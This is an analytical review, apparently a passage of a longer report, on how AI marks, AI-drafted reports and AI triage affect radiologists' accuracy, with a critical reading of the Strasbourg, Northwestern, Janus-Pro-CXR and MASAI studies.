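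On these figures, a provisional read gave almost no protection. The comparison may even overstate that protection, because the AI-first count can include errors that readers would have made anyway, while the AI-second count includes only correct answers that readers changed after seeing the AI's.

It is unclear why one group of radiologists almost never revised their answers while the other did so a third of the time. Moving a mammogram by one category is a smaller change than reversing a yes-or-no decision, and readers who have just filled in 33 answers may not want to revisit them. The Milan study also had only six readers. The two experiments only weakly support the idea that order alone makes a large difference to accuracy.

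### When the first opinion comes from a colleague

A human first reader can also anchor the second, so isolating the effect of AI requires comparing its influence with a colleague's. Sossavi and colleagues did this in Strasbourg. They randomly assigned half of each second reader's cases to an AI first read and half to a first read by one of five radiologists. Separately, they randomised whether the second reader knew if the first reader was AI or human. All marks appeared as identical boxes, so second readers could not identify the source from the style. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and made the final decision.

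The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. This left it with many more false alarms.

| | First read alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| AI first: specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Human first: sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Human first: specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The study's abstract gives 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's own sensitivity and specificity, but in the results these are the figures for the final decisions after an AI first read. The abstract therefore considerably overstates the AI's specificity. The authors' affiliations include Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI, although the results do not favour using it first. When the results are reweighted to a screening population in which 0.6% of cases are cancers, the AI-first design would recall 208 women per 1,000 and the human-first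 design 168. Both rates are far above those of any real programme, partly because the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

Even so, the second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected their colleagues. After adjusting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI first read as after a human one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Nearly all of this difference came from rejecting false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues attribute it to greater scrutiny of the AI, which is plausible, but the AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognise. Readers rejected 63% of its marks on benign macrocalcifications, coarse calcium deposits that are usually harmless, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. Some of the areas it marked contained nothing visible. A human first reader's false alarms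 are presumably more likely to worry another human too.

Second readers corrected missed cancers less often than false alarms. Across both arms, they found 20 of the 52 missed cancers and rejected 193 of the 394 false alarms.

Final sensitivity was lower after an AI first read than after a human one, even though the AI and the human first readers had about equal sensitivity. The likely cause is that second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them marked by the AI. Each arm had about 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so these dismissals lowered sensitivity by about 7 percentage points, more than the whole 5.5-point gap between the arms. Second readers probably recovered missed cancers about as well after the AI as after a colleague.

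That is quite different from automation bias. When an AI puts boxes on more than a quarter of healthy breasts, its users learn to dismiss boxes, including some that contain cancers. The readers in Nottingham and Strasbourg may have reacted to AI similarly. They discounted its marks fairly freely, and those in Nottingham seem to have been swayed more by the absence of a mark.

### How far the experiments carry over

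In an ordinary screening round, about one woman in a hundred has cancer. In the set that Taib and colleagues used, 40 of 60 mammograms showed cancer, in Milan half did, and in Strasbourg 85 of the 220 women had it. Researchers enrich their sets because an experiment with normal numbers would need thousands of reads to include a handful of AI errors, but the enrichment changes how people read. Wolfe, a Harvard specialist in visual search quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says readers miss more as disease becomes rarer. Radiologists in a laboratory expect cancer and look hard for it. After a week of screening in which nearly every mammogram was normal, they may more readily believe an AI that marks nothing.

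The AI's error rate in these experiments is also unrealistically high. It was wrong on 28 of 60 cases in Nottingham, and on 30% of cases in Milan and in the main set of Dratsch and colleagues. Readers who notice this many mistakes should become suspicious, so the experiments could understate deference to a product that is right nearly every time. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna similarly writes, in an editorial that Hall quotes, that radiologists used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update.

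Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Participants knew that no patient depended on their answers, so some may have checked less carefully, and many were using the software for the first time. But participants who knew that researchers were testing them, or who had cameras pointed at their eyes, may have checked more carefully than usual. The rates from these studies, including 0.45, are therefore unreliable estimates for a real clinic. The evidence for the direction of the effect when AI misses a cancer is stronger than the evidence for its size.

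Field studies are consistent with this. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports a prospective study in which 60 general radiologists found significantly more cancers with AI, reaching a rate similar to that of breast specialists. Field studies measure the net result over all images, most of which the AI reads correctly, while laboratory studies isolate the images it gets wrong. Readers can therefore defer to the AI's misses quite often and still find more cancers overall, provided that such misses are rare and its correct prompts are useful. The net gain alone does not show how many more cancers the readers would have caught if the AI's failure to flag them had not influenced the readers' judgment.

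### Changing what readers see and when

The most obvious remedy is to require a provisional read before revealing the AI's answer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites several experiments in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, particularly when the marks appeared with the image instead of after an initial decision. The procedure is also workable on a large scale. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues) reports that readers in the Swedish MASAI trial looked at each examination without the AI's marks and then with them. But the trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading, so its results do not show what effect the order had.

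How readers respond after seeing the AI's answer is less certain, and the veterinary and Milan experiments had conflicting results. Readers sometimes revise their assessment because they have reconsidered the image, and sometimes because they defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for changing their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they were about as likely to say that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

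A provisional read may also be unpopular. The veterinary radiologists who had to record one before seeing the AI's answer rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 in the other group, although both groups took about the same time. A hospital that introduces the step for safety should expect complaints that it wastes time, and should probably measure reading times to check whether they are accurate.

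Telling readers where an opinion came from takes almost no effort. In Strasbourg, disclosing whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These are probably shares of all readings, because second readers corrected nearly half of all first-reader errors. Disclosure did not keep readers from dismissing correct AI marks, which they did 7 times with the source disclosed and 6 times with it hidden. It could conceivably do harm at arbitration, where panels that know which opinion is the AI's sometimes overrule correct recalls. There is little left to gain from disclosure because most hospitals already tell radiologists when they are looking at AI marks.

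Hiding low scores would reduce clutter. In the Nottingham experiment, cases with no marks took a median of 25 seconds to read and cases with four or more took 34, though images that attract many marks may be slower to read anyway. But readers could not distinguish a cancer with a hidden low score from an image that the AI considers completely normal. The veterinary study suggests how much a cut-off matters. Its AI flagged findings at a confidence of 60% or more, and participants could see the confidence figure whether or not a finding was flagged. Those who committed to their own read first reported 25% of findings scored just below the cut-off and 40% of those just above it. Those who saw the AI first reported 20% and 48%, a jump that a few points of confidence can hardly justify.

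Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms, but they advise against increasing the number of prompts. These aims conflict for any given algorithm. Strasbourg illustrates the risk of a low threshold that produces too many false alarms. None of these experiments compared two display thresholds on the same images, which would be the obvious way to test this trade-off.

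Another idea is to show readers why the AI gave its answer, or how far to trust it. In the Milan study, heatmaps highlighting the areas behind the AI's assessment cut the number of wrong recommendations that readers followed from 65 to 32 of 180 when the AI came first, and from 61 to 31 when it came second. This is a large effect, but readers always used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, after seeing the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they may have exposed the false recommendations. They would not expose a genuine error in the same way, because the same faulty analysis would produce both the heatmap and the recommendation. The display used by Dratsch and colleagues also had a heatmap, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows, but their readers still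 followed most of the wrong suggestions.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system presented in December 2026 that indicates how reliable each AI reading is. Its sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct (the negative predictive value). That predictive value would be poor in ordinary screening, where calling every woman healthy would be right about 99% of the time, so the test set must have contained a much higher share of cancers. Neither figure measures whether radiologists became better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

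Training is the easiest remedy to recommend, but it has little direct evidence behind it. Dratsch suggests teaching radiologists how the system produces its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The Strasbourg readers had a half-hour practice session and a page on the AI's common failures, and they still dismissed 13 correct marks. Clauser would put more effort into the software, with each hospital regularly testing its AI on a separate set of local cases. Testing would not make radiologists defer less to the AI, but it could catch a decline in the AI's performance before they have relied on it for months.

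## AI-written draft reports that a radiologist edits

In the experiments so far, the AI gave readers a mark, a score or a category, and they still had to reach and record their own conclusions. Newer software also drafts the report from the images, and a radiologist edits and signs it. If the draft is ready before the radiologist has formed a view, this is AI-first reading, and the AI can influence every sentence of the final report.

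### From images to text

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, built its own system for drafting X-ray reports, described in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). When the radiographer finishes an X-ray, a server downloads the images, the most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part, and the reason for the examination. It shrinks the images and arranges them in one square picture, 1,024 pixels on each side, with the old examination on the left and the new one on the right. A neural network converts the picture into numbers, which a small language model uses, along with the clinical details, to write a report. Northwestern trained the model on 4.2 million of its own past examinations.

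The draft takes a median of three seconds to generate and goes into the reporting software, where the radiologist can insert it as a template by voice or by hand. According to Huang and colleagues, it was nearly always ready by the time the radiologist opened the examination. Only approved senior radiologists could see the draft, so doctors on the ward could not act on unsigned AI text.

Some of the system's limits follow from this design. All views of the new examination share 512 pixels of width, so each image in a two-view examination gets about 256, which may be too few to preserve fine lines and small shadows. The model also compares the new X-ray with only one earlier examination. A nodule that has grown slowly over five years might look stable next to last month's image, while a radiologist with access to all the earlier images could notice the change.

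Other products use separate detectors. The CT software from a2z Radiology AI looks for 182 findings and outputs a structured list, which a hospital's reporting system can turn into sentences. Janus-Pro-CXR, a chest X-ray system from Wuhan, combines the two approaches. Its classifier passes diagnoses to a language model, which writes the text. A fixed list makes it easier to test each finding separately, but a draft built only from that list will omit anything not on it.

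### How a draft differs from a mark

A draft report covers the whole examination, including the parts that look normal, while a mark points to one place on an image. A chest report often contains a line such as "No effusion or pneumothorax is seen". An effusion here is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. AI that only marks images leaves a missed pneumothorax unmarked, but drafting software that misses one may also write a fluent sentence ruling it out.

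When a draft omits a finding, the radiologist has nothing specific to check, as with the unmarked cancers in the Nottingham experiment. To catch the finding, the radiologist has to search the image as if there were no draft.

Correcting a draft also takes more work than accepting it. At Northwestern, each word that a radiologist changed was associated with about 1.2 extra seconds. Radiologists' changes still amounted to a median of 31% of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts, so they were not just signing the drafts. But many edits presumably concerned style, and the amount of editing doesn't show whether the radiologist found what the draft had left out.

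Polished writing can also make weak content harder to notice. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced radiologists to compare unedited Janus-Pro-CXR reports with reports that hospitals had published. The radiologists found it hard to tell them apart by style, but at least three of the five preferred the AI's report in only 15.3% of cases.

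### Time saved at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with AI-written drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using drafts. The average time from opening an examination to finishing the report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. This reduction of 29.4 seconds had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. A general speed-up in the department does not explain the result, because radiologists without the tool became slightly slower over the same period, though that change could be due to chance.

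The supplement gives separate times for each of the 22 radiologists, and they differ enormously.

| Radiologist | X-rays read with a draft | Average time before drafts | Average time with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,267 | 131 seconds | 128 seconds |
| 2 | 2,993 | 144 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 3 | 1,927 | 140 seconds | 139 seconds |
| 4 | 1,072 | 133 seconds | 136 seconds |
| The other 18 combined | 2,721 | 141 seconds | 127 seconds |

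Seven of the 22 radiologists were slower with AI drafts. These averages imply a total saving of about 61 hours, 49 of them from Radiologist 2. Across the other 21, the saving averaged about 5 seconds per report.

The headline figure is much larger because it is close to the simple average of the 22 radiologists' savings, which counts someone who read 29 X-rays as much as someone who read 3,267. Averaged over reports, the saving is about 18 seconds, from 138 to 120. Huang and colleagues found that the effect remained when they left out any one radiologist, but this check used the same statistical model. Their estimate that drafts would cut the work from 79 shifts to 67 also appears to use the larger figure. A hospital with mostly high-volume readers would probably save less time than these figures suggest.

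The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to insert a draft, so they may have used it more often on straightforward X-rays, which would exaggerate the time saved. The same problem could affect the group's follow-up on CT, which covered 52,230 scans and again compared reports written with drafts to earlier ones written without them, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025).

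### What 800 reviews can rule out

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the Northwestern reports, 400 written with drafts and 400 without, not knowing which were which. They interpreted the images themselves and scored each report's clinical accuracy from 1 to 4. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or in how often the reports omitted something. This is decent evidence that drafts did not cause a large drop in quality, but it can't rule out a small increase in dangerous errors.

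Suppose the reviewers had found no dangerous errors in the 400 reports written with drafts. If the true error rate is p, the probability of 400 clean reports is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/400, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians use the name "rule of three" for the general result that, after n cases without an event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is roughly 3/n.

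Here the limit is 0.75%, or one report in 133. Even if the reviewers had found no dangerous errors, there could still have been about 90 among the 11,980 reports written with drafts. For chest X-rays alone, with 200 reviews of reports written with drafts, the limit is 1.5%. Any dangerous error the reviewers found would raise these limits.

Comparing the two groups is even harder. If drafts doubled the rate of dangerous errors from 1% to 2%, reviewers would expect to find about 4 in the group without drafts and 8 in the group with them. A study of this size would detect that difference only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 2,300 reviews in each group. Disagreement among reviewers makes detection even less likely, and reviewers at Northwestern gave unanimous scores for only 61% of reports.

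Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to signed reports. Across all 23,960 reports, they found 17 among those written with drafts and 16 among the others. These counts include only mistakes that somebody noticed. If a radiologist accepts a draft that omits a small nodule, there may be no addendum for years.

### The pneumothorax test

A separate part of the Northwestern study gives a better idea of what drafts leave out. For 11 weeks, software searched the AI's draft text for signs of a new and clinically important pneumothorax. It ran on 97,651 X-rays without alerting anyone, and the researchers compared its flags with the radiologists' final reports.

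The software flagged 78 examinations, and 56 of these had a pneumothorax. Radiologists had called the clinical team about 33 pneumothoraces that met the criteria, and the software detected 24 of them (73%). The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 56% to 85%. These figures exclude any pneumothorax that both the software and the radiologist missed.

In the other nine cases, the draft text ruled out a significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so these were difficult findings, but a radiologist had still considered them important enough to report by phone. A radiologist who had started from one of these drafts would have had to replace the sentence denying the pneumothorax. The study does not show how often radiologists would do so.

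The same test shows that draft text can be useful as an alert. Flags were available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax that a preliminary reading had missed, then called the patient back six hours later. An alert could have prevented this without anyone basing a report on the draft.

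### Junior radiologists with drafts

Bai and colleagues tested Janus-Pro-CXR prospectively at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 20 radiologists with one to three years' experience to work with or without its drafts. Two radiologists, one from each group, read the chest X-ray of each of the 296 patients. A senior radiologist then reviewed and corrected the reports before the hospital issued a result.

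| | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |
| Quality score from experts (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score (out of 5) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Share of patients given a diagnosis of pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence on speed than the Northwestern study. But each group had only ten radiologists, and the analysis treated the 296 patients as the units of comparison. If one group happened to include a few fast readers, its advantage would look more certain than it was.

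The pneumonia result deserves more attention than the time saving. Both groups read images from the same patients, so the difference of about 48 diagnoses must come from how they read them. Either the unaided radiologists missed many cases, or the draft led its users to diagnose pneumonia in patients who did not have it. Bai and colleagues suggest that drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to make firmer diagnoses, for example by changing "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis". But removing "possible" improves a report only if the diagnosis is right. The study used the published reports as its reference standard, rather than CT scans or the patients' later course, and the senior radiologists who finalised those reports had seen the junior radiologists' versions.

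The higher quality scores fit the idea that drafts help inexperienced readers most. When the five experts compared the two reports for each patient, at least three preferred the one written with a draft in 54.3% of cases. Bai and colleagues plan to explore sending AI drafts straight to the senior radiologist, which would remove one of the two human reads. Every report in this study had both reads, so the results can't show whether that would be safe.

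### Reader tests and self-reported bias

Other reader studies have found time savings. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that five radiologists reading 758 chest X-rays saved an average of 14 seconds per image with drafts. Their sensitivity for certain findings also rose. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* reports that drafts listing findings without conclusions or recommendations cut reading time by about a quarter on 756 X-rays. The radiologists accepted more of the drafts as the trial went on. They may have learned where the AI was reliable, or they may have begun to check less, and acceptance rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

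Some newer models write out their reasoning as well as a report. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, tested an Nvidia model with two radiologists and ten cases. The radiologists first dictated a report without AI. They then saw the case again with a list of abnormalities from the AI, and a third time with its full reasoning and a finished report that they could paste in and edit. For abnormal cases, average time fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5. For normal cases it hardly changed, because radiologists usually start those reports from a standard template.

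The radiologists had already read each case twice by the third round, so some of the saving must come from familiarity. The study is also a poor test of anchoring, because the radiologists wrote their own reports before seeing anything from the AI. Hospitals would not use a product meant to save dictation this way.

In a questionnaire, both radiologists generally agreed with the statement "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions," but they would have given the same answer if the AI had biased them without their noticing. Radiologists who knew that a draft had misled them would presumably have corrected the report. The CT follow-up, *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limitation. It describes a preliminary study in which radiologists gave favourable confidence ratings and their average reported time fell by 50%.

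### Counting the errors that survive editing

A direct test of editing as a safety check would be to plant known errors in drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports. The Northwestern study, the Janus-Pro-CXR study and Nvidia's chest X-ray test instead measured the quality of finished reports or asked radiologists for their opinions, so it is difficult to tell from them how well editing catches errors.

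The share of signed reports with a dangerous error inherited from the draft is e × s, where e is the share of drafts that contain such an error and s is the share of those errors that the radiologist fails to correct. With hypothetical values of 5% for e and 10% for s, the result is 0.5%, or one report in 200. This is below the 0.75% limit calculated above, so a review of 400 reports could find no such errors.

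An experiment could measure s directly by planting 200 errors in drafts and counting how many survive editing. If 20 survived, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. The planted errors would need to include both omissions and false findings, since radiologists probably catch them at different rates. They should also be errors that real drafting software makes, because obviously absurd ones would be too easy to catch. The experiment would also need a group that reads the same images without drafts, because radiologists would have missed some of the omitted findings anyway.

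Such an experiment would still have the weaknesses of other laboratory studies, in particular an unusually high error rate that makes participants suspicious. A hospital could reduce this problem by mixing a few altered drafts into a large set of archived cases and having radiologists report them all under ordinary time pressure.

### Checking the draft automatically

Software can check a draft before a radiologist sees it. Fixed rules can catch a report that places a fracture in the left wrist in one sentence and the right in another, or that refers to an earlier scan that does not exist. A second language model can check for less obvious problems, such as a conclusion more definite than the findings support.

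*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of check in a simulation. Six language models used invented patient records to write three kinds of document, including summaries of findings for meetings about cancer patients. Some records contained misleading information, such as a letter from another hospital naming the wrong side of the body. The models made 1,638 attempts in total.

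| Checks applied | Attempts with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a second language model | 13.2% |

Rules alone may have had no effect, since the confidence interval included zero. With both checks, high-severity errors fell by about a third. However, between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would not have caused an error. If a radiologist had to review these false alarms, the extra work could cancel out the time saved by drafting. In the simulation, the blocked model revised its own work, so false alarms took no human time.

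The result applies only partly to draft reports, because these models worked from text, not images. A text checker can compare a summary with the records it was based on, but a draft made from an X-ray has no source text to check against. If the draft omits a nodule and is otherwise consistent, a checker that reads only text will not detect the omission.

A checker that also analyses the X-ray could catch the omission, but it would be another AI reader, and it would be less useful the more its misses overlapped with the drafting model's. Two models trained on similar images and reports may well miss the same small nodule. Text checks are still useful for catching contradictions and wrong-side errors, which can seriously harm patients.

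### Withholding the draft

A radiologist could also make a provisional read before seeing an AI draft. The radiologist would dictate a few words, such as "small left effusion, otherwise clear", and the software would then reveal the draft and highlight where it differs from the dictation. The draft could still supply the standard wording and the sentences about normal anatomy.

The extra step of recording the findings cancels the average time saving per report at Northwestern if it adds more than about 18 seconds. It might add less than that, because the radiologist has to put the findings into words anyway. A provisional opinion also offers limited protection if the radiologist abandons it as soon as the draft differs from it, as readers in the Milan experiment did about a third of the time.

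A hospital could also use the AI as a second reader by having the radiologist write the whole report first, with an alert where the AI's findings differ. The Northwestern group already used software that recognises findings in report text for its pneumothorax test, so the technical step is feasible. But this design saves no dictation, so it is a different product from the drafting software that vendors are selling.

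### What regulators have approved

In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, its software for drafting chest X-ray reports. The FDA gives this status to promising devices for serious conditions to speed up their development and review. The designation does not permit Aidoc to sell First Read, and Aidoc says in a footnote that the software is investigational and not cleared or approved by the FDA. The designation covers only four life-threatening findings, although Aidoc describes the product as a broad analysis of chest X-rays.

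In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced a European certification for a2z-Drafter, the CT software with 182 findings. A private body that assesses medical devices certified it for triage, detection and help with drafting as Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes. European hospitals can therefore buy it, but it is neither cleared nor on sale in the United States.

An FDA clearance applies to a particular product and a particular use, so the term "FDA-cleared" can be misleading here. Both companies have FDA-cleared triage software for abdominal CT, and Aidoc says First Read is built on the same architecture, but that clearance does not cover writing reports. A hospital told that a drafting product is cleared should check the device's intended use in the FDA's public database. If the entry covers only moving urgent scans to the top of a worklist, the FDA has not assessed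 the drafts.

### Independent review and the time saving

According to a2z Radiology AI, the physician using its software "independently reviews the complete study" and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Northwestern required radiologists to attest that they had interpreted the images independently. These conditions make the radiologist responsible but limit how much time a draft can save.

Suppose a report normally takes L seconds of looking at images and W seconds of writing. A radiologist who reviews the whole examination independently still spends L seconds looking, and then needs C seconds to compare the draft with what they saw and E seconds to correct it. The time saved is

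(L + W) − (L + C + E) = W − C − E

Radiologists spend the same time looking at the images with or without a draft, so any saving has to come from writing. If a report takes 140 seconds, of which 50 are writing, a draft saves 20 seconds only if the radiologist can compare it with their own findings and correct it in 30. That seems possible for a routine chest X-ray with a good draft. A large saving on a complicated scan seems less likely.

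Vendors are not always clear about whether they intend to shorten interpretation, reporting or both. Aidoc says First Read aims to reduce the time spent on "reporting and interpretation", but its chief executive says in the same announcement that AI will let radiologists spend more time on interpretation. The shortage of radiologists makes any time saving attractive.

The studies at Northwestern and in China both timed looking and writing together, so they can't show where the savings came from. In Nvidia's chest X-ray test, drafts saved no time on normal cases, which suggests that they mainly replace writing. But the radiologists said that a bare list of abnormalities saved them little time because they still had to go back to the image to locate and describe each finding. Myronenko and colleagues report that the radiologists also confirmed the findings when they had the full text, though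 perhaps with a quicker look.

A hospital could test whether drafts save time on writing or on looking at the images by randomly assigning examinations to show the draft either at the start or only after the radiologist has recorded findings. If both versions save about the same time, the saving comes from writing. If showing the draft later removes most of the saving, and the extra step takes only a few seconds, radiologists who saw the draft early were probably spending less time looking at the images, and their attestations of independent review would be hard to trust.

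## AI that reads first and decides how many humans read

In ordinary double reading, two people read every mammogram, even those that look plainly normal. In triage, the AI scores every examination, and the programme uses the scores to send most of them to one radiologist and the rest to two. Unlike drafting software, which changes what a radiologist starts from, triage can reduce the number of radiologists who read an examination.

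### Who looks at a low-score mammogram

The images go from the scanner to the software, which returns a score, often from 1 to 10. Examinations that score below the programme's preset cut-off go to one reader, and the others go to two. In some designs, the readers see the score before they open the images, and they may also see marks on suspicious areas. Humans still make every decision to recall.

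This design removes a safeguard, the second human reader, from low-score cases. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one person reads the examination, and that person often knows the score was low. In exchange, every examination gets an AI read, and the readers of high-score cases get a warning and marks that ordinary double reading doesn't provide.

In the earlier example of 10,000 women with 80 cancers, suppose the AI gives its top score to 1,000 women, who have 68 of the cancers. These women still get two readers each, while the other 9,000, who have 12 cancers, get one, so the total falls from 20,000 readings to 11,000. If two readers would miss 5 of those 12 cancers and one reader would miss 6, the programme misses one more cancer in the low-score group. It still finds more cancers overall if the warning and the marks help readers find two more of the 68. But a radiologist who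 relaxes on seeing a low score might miss 9 of the 12, and the programme would then have to find more than four extra cancers in the high-score group to increase the total found.

The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a simulation by Balta and colleagues in which examinations that AI scored from 1 to 7 got one reader instead of two. This reduced workload by 32.6% without missing any cancer that screening had found. But simulations like this can't show how much less careful radiologists become when they see an AI score, because they reuse the decisions of radiologists who never saw one.

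### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested triage on real screening decisions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow for AI-supported reading, which used Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

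| AI score | Human readers | What the readers had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks |
| 9.8 and above (the top 1%) | Two | The same, plus an instruction to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

In MASAI, readers saw the AI's score in the worklist and beside the images from the start. The AI's marks stayed hidden until readers turned them on, which they were instructed to do at the end of each reading. MASAI therefore does not fit neatly under either "first reader" or "second reader".

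The randomisation was good. The image archive assigned each examination after the radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew her group. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. They necessarily knew which group they were reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the two-year follow-up. The table combines results from the two papers.

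| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, because only 7.2% of the women scored 10. The percentage of time saved may be smaller, since a high-score case with marks to check probably takes longer to read than an average one.

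Detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1, an increase of about 20% that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. But for the overall increase to go from 20% to 29%, detection would have to be roughly 60% higher among the last quarter of the women. Learning alone seems unlikely to explain that much, so chance probably contributed.

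Despite the instruction, the readers recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI ranked in the top 1%, so the AI group had just seven more false alarms than the other group.

### What "non-inferior" means

A trial that uses fewer human readers has to check for missed cancers, usually by measuring the interval cancer rate. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could be confident that its interval cancer rate was less than 20% above that of double reading. This 20% limit is called the non-inferiority margin. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the double-reading rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of the interval was just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion.

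The data don't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends above 1. They are compatible with anything from a true reduction of 35% to a true increase of 18%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts as 82 and 93. If both groups had the same underlying rate, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), and the actual gap is 11.

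The same article nevertheless states that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the same percentage but correctly calls it non-significant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

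A margin of 20% on a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 allows about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Choosing that margin requires a judgment about whether avoiding 44% of readings would justify the risk, which can't be settled statistically.

### Where the extra cancers came from

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). These figures are easy to misread because they count interval cancers as the misses.

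Random assignment should have made the amount of cancer in the two groups nearly equal, yet within two years doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers and both groups had 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

Some of the 65 are presumably cancers that the next screening round would have found, and finding them early may well help the women. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm. Chance could also account for some. If most were early finds, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening. Kristina Lång of Lund University, who leads the trial, plans to study that round, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

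The types of the 76 additional cancers are somewhat reassuring. Of these, 53 were invasive, and most of the invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, which is the most likely to be harmless.

Invasive lobular cancer was an exception, as screening found 31 cases with AI and 40 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but MASAI offers no sign that AI helps to find more of these cancers, which were often the ones human readers missed in the Strasbourg experiment.

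### A package that the trial cannot take apart

MASAI changed the number of readers, showed them the AI's score and marks, and told them to recall most of the highest-scoring women, so its results reflect the combined effect of these changes. For example, the observed gain of 76 cancers could have come from the marks revealing 90 more while removing the second reader lost 14, or from the marks revealing 76 while removing the second reader lost none. A third group, with two human readers and the AI's marks on every suspicious case, would have shown how much detection a programme loses by reducing the number of readings.

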